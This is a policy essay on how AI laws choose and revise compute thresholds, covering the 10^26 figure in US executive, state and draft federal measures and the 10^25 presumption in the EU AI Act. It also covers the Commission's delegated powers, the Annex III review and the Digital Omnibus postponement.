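### An example in an appendix

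Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to predict which models would be dangerous, so they listed several ways to decide which models to regulate in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The simplest was to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations.

They then used the same number for a different purpose, suggesting an exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" so that small companies and universities could be sure the rules did not apply to them. An exemption works as long as no model below the line is dangerous, because regulators can still examine the models above it one by one. A threshold that triggers duties automatically is harder to set, because it should also avoid burdening harmless models.

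Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw the main problem with a fixed threshold. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how new models perform on standard tests, and compared this to how American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. None of the state laws that now use 10^26 includes such a formula.

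They also worried that somemight take a freely released model below the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the threshold. California's law partly addresses this by counting both the original training run and any later training that a developer adds.

### A provisional number in an executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23.

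Both figures in the order were provisional. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers must report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 figure applied only until the secretary issued that definition. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final.

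In the order, the drafters did not explain why they chose 10^26. They may have taken the number from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had appeared three months earlier, but the timing is weak evidence. The drafters also departed from the paper by setting a separate threshold for specialized biological models, which Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws, and by covering large computing clusters.

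Both groups could have reached the same number independently. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. A threshold there would cover the next generation of models and leave out everything already on sale. The White House had recently used a similar cutoff, described in words, in the voluntary safety commitments it obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. A number would have been easier to enforce than that description, but this explanation is also an inference.

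### From Washington to the states

Before Trump revoked the order, the Biden administration had used the same threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule as well.

California legislators had started earlier with SB 1047, which used 10^26 when it was introduced in February 2024. The April text, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also covered models that a developer could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This comparison would have kept the law up to date as training became more efficient, but developers would have had to predict how well their models would perform. The final bill dropped the comparison and added a cost test of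 $100 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, he then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The group considered compute a useful threshold but preferred to combine it with other measures.

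SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test for the strictest duties. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a bill with the same compute figure. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency, and covering the wrong models does less harm when the duties are light, so the two decisions are more consistent than they appear. In the law's findings, the Legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

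New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test as well. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language.

| Measure | Status | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data |
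| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million (final version) |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, at first with a cost test and a provision on distillation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Same as California |
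| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Same as California |

The number was copied without its qualifications. It was an example in the paper and a placeholder in Biden's order, but it became a fixed figure in state statutes. Similarly, the headnote to Judge Newman's opinion on corporations left out his "I presume".

### What 10^26 operations cost

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated how much a developer would have to spend to cross the threshold. He started with Nvidia's H100, the company's latest AI chip at the time, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low precision. Training runs waste much of that capacity, so he assumed that a developer would achieve 40 percent of it, which is 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per chip per hour.

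Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 145 days of work for 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $69.4 million. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, for a total of about $104 million. The same method gives $10.4 million for 10^25 operations.

This is close to the figure Anderljung and colleagues gave in a footnote, nearly $100 million or more. It explains why legislators could treat 10^26 operations and $100 million as almost the same test. In 2024 few companies had spent that much on a single training run, and those that had could afford to comply with reporting rules.

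### How far a fixed line drifts

The two tests diverge as technology improves, and both track capability less closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation.

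If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the gain after three years is 216-fold, and a capability that required 10^26 operations in 2023 would require about 4.6 × 10^23. At Clark's 2024 prices, the cost would fall from $104 million to about $480,000. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the three-year gain is 27-fold, and the same capability would require about 3.7 × 10^24 operations and cost $3.9 million. The compute required would fall to a tenth of the threshold after about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

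These figures are rough. They describe average test performance, and a small model that matches an older one on average may still be worse at a dangerous skill. Nobody knew in 2023 what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do, because nobody had released one. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass the threshold, in February 2025.

The calculation also assumes that the law targets a fixed level of capability. If so, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. But if the law is meant to cover only the leading models of the day, the threshold should rise as their developers use more computation. SB 53 supports both readings. Its purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm, but its instructions for updating the definition refer to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

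People who agree that 10^26 is out of date can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 legislators want to lower the threshold, 40 want to raise it and 20 want to keep it. If those who want a change would rather keep the current threshold than move it in the opposite direction, 10^26 beats either alternative by 60 votes to 40. The threshold could therefore stay at 10^26 for years, even though it is most legislators' second choice.

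### Too many models and too few

Forecasters expect the number of models above the threshold to grow quickly. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning estimate that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25. They expect each year to add more models than the year before.

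Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred, many of which pose no catastrophic risk. But the number of models exaggerates how far the burden of California's law will spread. A few developers release most of the large models, so the number of companies covered will grow more slowly. Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less would also avoid the law's strictest duties.

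Some of the most capable models are below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

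This matters more than the forecasts, because the 2023 argument for the threshold depended on the most capable models also using the most computation. A model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations now legally counts as a frontier model, while a rival's better model trained with 8 × 10^25 does not. The forecasts may be too high, since they rely partly on outside estimates of the kind Kaplan corrected. Epoch AI points out that its projections will also err in the opposite direction, missing more of the models just above the threshold as the frontier advances and those models attract less attention.

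The legal gap is narrower than the technical one because California's law places some duties on companies rather than on individual models. A company that has trained any model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must meet those duties however small its other models are. The duties that apply to each frontier model do not cover models below the threshold. A new company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would avoid both sets of duties, even if one of its models were the best in the world.

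The disclosure also weakens plans for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters. As backslashN points out, such plans assume that nobody can build a dangerous model on the smaller clusters that inspectors would not monitor.

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's main provisions, which include independent evaluations of frontier models and preemption of some state AI laws. The draft classifies models as frontier models if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the states' threshold.

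David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked that figure the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that larger companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

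The point about costs is sound. If compliance costs $2 million, it adds 20 percent to a $10 million training run but only 2 percent to a $100 million one. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected. Either figure would cover Anthropic, while only the lower one would cover some smaller competitors. That is a reason to examine the company's motives, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. A revenue test could also protect small companies without changing the threshold.

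The comparison with leading models is less convincing. Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan disclosed that some frontier Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold.

Training has also become more efficient since Biden's order. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 operations in 2026 achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. If it grows sixfold each year, the 2023 equivalent is 2.2 × 10^27. Measured by capability, Anthropic's line is therefore more lenient than 10^26 was when Biden adopted it. Sacks could reply that his question was about the frontier, which has moved much further, so he and Anthropic partly disagree about what the threshold is for.

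AI safety advocates also criticized Anthropic's draft bill, but for different reasons. They argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

Congress also had before it the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft released on June 4, 2026, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The two drafts' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but either draft would limit the states' power to choose their own rules.

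### Compute as a first filter

The best defense of a compute threshold is that it can serve as an initial filter even if computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute only in this way, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what a developer has to do about a particular model. It also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes.

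The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training, because developers know in advance how much computation they will use. Benchmark scores are available only after training, when a dangerous model might already be in use inside the company or vulnerable to theft.

Researchers have proposed measures that track capability more closely than compute does. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. He suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would cover a developer efficient enough to reach that loss while staying below a compute threshold.

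Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. A compute measure at least includes that stage if the law counts all of a model's training, as California's does.

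A compute threshold can reasonably cover some harmless models if the duties it triggers are light. The duties in the three state laws mainly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so covering a harmless model places little burden on a large company. This justification weakens as legislators attach heavier duties to the same threshold.

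The defense is also much weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them at the next stage. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a more serious problem for the defense than the forecasts of hundreds of covered models. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold or by adding a second test for capable models that used less computation. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 had such a test, and New York's provision on distillation would have covered some of these models.

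### Thresholds that move

A threshold could also adjust automatically, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. A threshold set at 10^26 operations in 2023 and lowered as training became more efficient would now be between 4.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^24, depending on which rate of efficiency improvement the law used. That is an eightfold difference within three years. Inflation adjustments work partly because a government agency publishes an accepted price index. AI has no official index of training efficiency, although the scale built by Ho and colleagues shows how someone might construct one.

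A falling threshold would also cover more developers. If it fell to the level of a $480,000 training run, it would include universities and small companies, which the 2023 paper proposed exempting. Legislators would have to be confident that models at that level were dangerous enough to justify the burden.

Kumar and Manning examine the opposite approach, a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Suppose the law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. If the largest used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and it rises to 2 × 10^26 when someone trains a model with 2 × 10^27. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the annual number above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

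That stability suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But a new model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered before the larger run and exempt after it, though it would be no safer. A developer planning a training run would also have to guess what its competitors were about to do.

Such a rule depends on knowing how much computation the largest model used, which companies often keep secret. If regulators believed the largest run used 10^27 operations when it used 3 × 10^26, they would set the line at 10^26 instead of 3 × 10^25 and miss every model in between. Kaplan's statement that outsiders had typically overestimated Claude's training compute suggests this could easily happen. Requiring companies to report their compute to regulators confidentially would solve much of the problem.

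*Frontier AI Regulation* describes a third kind of moving threshold, which follows evidence about safety. Regulators would identify the most capable models that testing had shown to be safe, and apply the rules only to models expected to exceed them. The threshold would then rise when regulators learned that more capable models were safe, not merely because a company had bought more chips. This approach fits the purpose of the law best, but it is the hardest to apply. A new model trained with less computation than a safe one may still be riskier because of a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive information from both developers to find out.

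### Who can change California's number

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. Because the bill covered only models that met both thresholds, lowering the compute threshold would have had little effect, though the agency could still have raised it. At Clark's prices, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, so models at that level would have remained exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to include them.

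Cheaper computing would have narrowed the law further. If the price per operation had halved, a developer could have used about 1.9 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. SB 1047's updating mechanism therefore could not correct the error its drafters had most reason to expect.

Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust its definitions by regulation. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, legislators replaced this power with an annual report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that any change must now go through the Legislature.

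By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to vote on them. Changing a definition would require a bill that passes both houses and that the governor signs or allows to become law.

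The law lists five things the department must take into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

The last three all favor compute over a test of capability. None of them concerns how well a definition separates dangerous models from harmless ones, although the department must also consider technological developments and the scientific literature. The review therefore seems more likely to change the number than to replace compute with another measure.

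The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It can still take the disclosure into account, because the law refers to recent evidence, but companies and researchers have had no formal opportunity to comment on what it means for the threshold. Their next chance will presumably come with the report due in 2028.

The Legislature may reopen SB 53 sooner for other reasons. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. Legislators who take these up could revise the definition in the same bill. They will also have more reason to get it right, since a company will care much more about a threshold that exposes it to a shutdown order than about one that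 requires it to publish documents.

Congress could define the threshold first. SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act's definition and left California's law in force, the department would have to give weight to a federal threshold of 10^26, the same as California's. If Congress passed Anthropic's definition instead, the department would have to give weight to 10^25.

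## The EU AI Act and its powers of revision

California's legislators removed the power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, but the European Union kept similar powers in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend several numbers and lists by delegated act, which can change non-essential parts of a law without reopening the rest. The Commission must also review parts of the Act every year.

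The Act bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the EU had amended it once, through the ordinary process for passing a law.

### A definition that many laws share

Every duty the Act places on AI systems depends on how it defines an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software built with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act. The list was so broad that it could have covered a statistical formula that a bank had used for decades.

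During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the list with a description of what an AI system does. According to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the deal of December 2023 followed the approach of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Under the final text, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A thermostat that learns from a household's habits when to turn on the heating probably qualifies, whereas one that turns it on at 18 degrees only follows a rule that a person wrote.

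The OECD had changed its own definition of an AI system a month earlier, in November 2023. The 2019 version described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new version allows for implicit objectives, which a system may learn from data without anyone writing them down. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it fits chatbots better.

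Congress had already copied most of the OECD's 2019 definition into a 2020 statute. President Biden's executive order adopted the statute's definition nine days before the OECD revised its own, and the revision changed neither American text. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, Colorado's AI law of the same year and SB 53 have since used the newer wording with small variations.

No single body can now change the definition for everyone. The OECD works by consensus and cannot amend a statute. The EU can amend only its own law, which takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. If it changed the definition alone, it would face the first-mover problem that Farrell and Saloner described. Other EU laws also rely on the definition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, inserted references to AI systems "within the meaning of" the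 Act into seven articles of the EU's aviation safety law. Any change to the definition would affect those articles too.

The EU therefore replaced a definition that the Commission could update with one that it cannot. That may have been a good choice, since a description of what systems do should need fewer updates than a list of techniques. Negotiators also argued about it for more than two years before deciding. The Commission still has some influence over how the definition is interpreted. In February 2025 it published guidelines on which simple systems it considers outside the definition, though they do not bind the courts.

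### Where 10^25 came from

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added one, and its compute threshold emerged near the end of the negotiations. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) for the final round listed three topics that still needed separate compromise texts, including general-purpose models and the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

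Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges*, published on December 7, 2023, relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that, under one of the compromise documents, models trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as "systemic". The negotiators reached a deal the next day.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate foundation model developers at all as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations. That question is separate from where to set the threshold. According to Techzine, the Commission said at a press conference that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. Hacker (2023) objected on December 9 that the threshold was too high because, to his knowledge, it covered only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and one or two others.

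The EU and Biden thresholds are consecutive powers of ten, and the estimate of GPT-4's training compute falls between them. The EU's lower threshold therefore covered GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, while Biden's did not. Neither threshold appears to be based on evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

### How the presumption works

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

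The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, a company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a model far weaker than the best of 2026 could submit test results that show the gap. If the Commission rejected the argument, the company would have to evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

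The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power would matter for an unusually efficient model of the kind Kaplan disclosed, since the Commission could examine its capabilities instead of its training compute. The American laws based on 10^26 have no equivalent.

### A power that the Commission has not used

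Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission judges when it arises.

The article's examples of reasons to change the threshold can conflict. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the leading models. The Act's focus on the most advanced models and most of the complaints also support raising it.

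Requests to revise the threshold for AI models with "systemic risk" began before the rules applied. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the French government wanted a new threshold by that August, when developers' duties would start. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* then reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

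By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months. The July amendments did not change Article 51. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), with the 2023 threshold still in place. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the threshold or published a draft.

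Delegated acts face few procedural obstacles. Once the Commission adopts one, it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

A more likely explanation is that the Commission loses little by waiting. It can still accept a developer's argument that a particular model is harmless, and it can concentrate its enforcement on the leading companies. The burden falls on the developers of ordinary models, who must file notifications and arguments or comply with duties meant for others. If it revised the threshold, the Commission would also have to decide whether the number should track a fixed level of danger or the current frontier, and someone could object to any number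 it chose.

Its inaction may also have had an accidental benefit. The obvious higher threshold is 10^26, which would match the American laws. But some of Anthropic's frontier models fall below that level, so the change might have removed the presumption from models that the EU most wants to cover. The current threshold looked too high to Hacker in 2023, while governments in 2026 found it too low. It seems less likely than the American one to miss a leading model, though it also includes many ordinary ones.

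Applying any compute threshold also requires knowing how much computation developers used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which three civil-society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute.

### The list of high-risk uses

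Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk, grouped into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Software that screens job applicants is on the list, for example. Its developer will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

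The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list, or modify one, by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. The second condition is hard to meet unless another law already provides the same protection, so adding uses is probably easier than removing them.

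Adding a new area of high-risk uses, or a new ban, requires an amendment to the Act. Under Article 112, as published by the European Commission, the Commission must assess the listed high-risk uses and the bans once a year, but need not report on the areas until August 2028. The first evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on May 20, 2026 and proposed no change to Annex III. The Commission consulted governments, collected 547 responses from companies, organizations and individuals, and examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Its evidence was already old, since the incident data ended in May 2025 and the public consultation closed that July.

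Many governments told the Commission that it was too early to change the list. About a fifth of the respondents to the public consultation suggested additions. The Commission treated everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so the consultation gives little idea of how many people actively supported the list.

The incidents were more informative. About 30 percent of them, or some 1,100, deserved a closer look, and a third of those probably belonged to one of the eight areas. Many of these involved uses already on the list. But the Commission also found "a considerable number" that fell in a listed area even though no listed use clearly covered them. A significant share involved political disinformation, often fake videos and images. The Commission decided to monitor them, partly because other EU laws already address some of the harm.

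The Commission also chose to monitor chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support, software that screens tenants, and AI used in debt collection and in insurance other than life and health cover. Companion chatbots do not fit clearly into any of the eight areas to which the delegated power is limited, so the Commission might need new legislation to list them, even if there were strong evidence of harm.

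Governments reasonably wanted to wait for experience before changing the list, but the duties on high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. The July amendments then postponed those duties for the listed uses to December 2027. The review of the eight areas is due only eight months later, and the Commission must report on its use of the delegated powers by November 2028, when the duties will have applied for 11 months. The EU thus made Collingridge's dilemma worse by postponing the rules that would have provided the experience governments wanted.

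As of early December 2026, the Commission had not added anything to Annex III or removed anything from it. It had also not published the second yearly review, which its first report had promised for 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026.

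The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the availability of the tools companies needed to comply. The duties for Annex III would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that those tools were available, and no later than December 2, 2027. Governments complained that the criteria were unclear and the date unpredictable, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*. The final law dropped the condition and kept December 2, 2027 as the fixed start date for Annex III.

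The Parliament approved the law on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
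| National test environments for AI ("regulatory sandboxes") | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images | None | December 2, 2026 |

### How far late standards were the reason

The amending law gives two main reasons for the postponement. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards, and governments were late in setting up national authorities.

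A harmonized standard turns a general legal duty into specific steps. For example, the Act requires developers to manage quality, and a standard sets out the procedures and records this involves. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties the standard covers.

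The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delay in the harmonized standards. In May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, the Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The drafters therefore began work without knowing the final duties. The organizations missed the April deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonized standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, more than two months after the duties would have started, and the others were still unfinished.

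The national authorities were also well behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Late standards were therefore a genuine reason for the postponement, though a stronger one for some companies than for others. Most developers of systems in Annex III could have assessed their own compliance without a standard, at greater expense and with less certainty. Some manufacturers of regulated products, however, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonized standards covering all the requirements. Without the standards, they would have had to pay an outside body for the assessment.

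But missing standards don't explain the whole package, since several of the final amendments had little to do with them. Support for a pause had also grown in 2025 among governments and from the Commission's technology chief. In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews expected these supporters to disagree about how far the changes should go.

### Timetable or substance?

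In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding, especially for high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. The National Law Review calls the Omnibus the first substantive amendment to the Act and warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause.

Raposo is right about the provisions examined here. The Omnibus did not change the definition of an AI system, the 10^25 presumption, the wording of Annex III or the Commission's power to amend it. But it did change the substance elsewhere, adding two bans and moving machinery out of the Act's main regime, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee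 that employees reach any particular level.

One amendment in the Omnibus probably narrowed Annex III without changing its text. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI used as a "safety component", and the amendment redefined that term. For example, AI that a water company uses solely to improve efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In the public consultation, some respondents had asked the Commission to widen the same entry.

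The negotiations help explain which parts changed. Talks broke down in April 2026 after 12 hours, although the Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the postponement. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* attributes the breakdown to a dispute over how the Act should overlap with existing product laws. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament wanted manufacturers to comply mainly through those product laws. Manufacturers had a specific complaint and an existing law they preferred. Nobody seems to have had as strong an interest in reopening the definition of AI, and with the August deadline approaching, each additional dispute put the postponement at risk.

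The two new bans are the clearest case of the EU responding to evidence. The Commission's review had found that the existing bans did not cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The November proposal did not include the new bans, but the Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations. The fix came quickly because an amending law was already under way.

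The Omnibus also gave the Commission the power to relax some of the Act's duties where a product law already provides equal protection. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts for this by August 2, 2027. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, which may be one reason the threshold has not changed.

### The case for and against the delay

The best argument for the delay is that the original date would have imposed costs without providing much protection. Companies would have had to interpret general duties themselves, then perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. In many countries, no authority was ready to answer their questions or check the results. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

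Fixed dates also make planning easier. But Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. Governments asked in 2025 what would happen if the tools were still missing at the later date, but the final law only directs the Commission to ensure that they are ready in time. A company that expects a second postponement has a reason to put off preparing, and if enough companies wait, that postponement becomes harder to refuse.

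The people these systems assess lose the most from the delay. For another 16 months, someone an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan will lack the protection of the Act's high-risk rules, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

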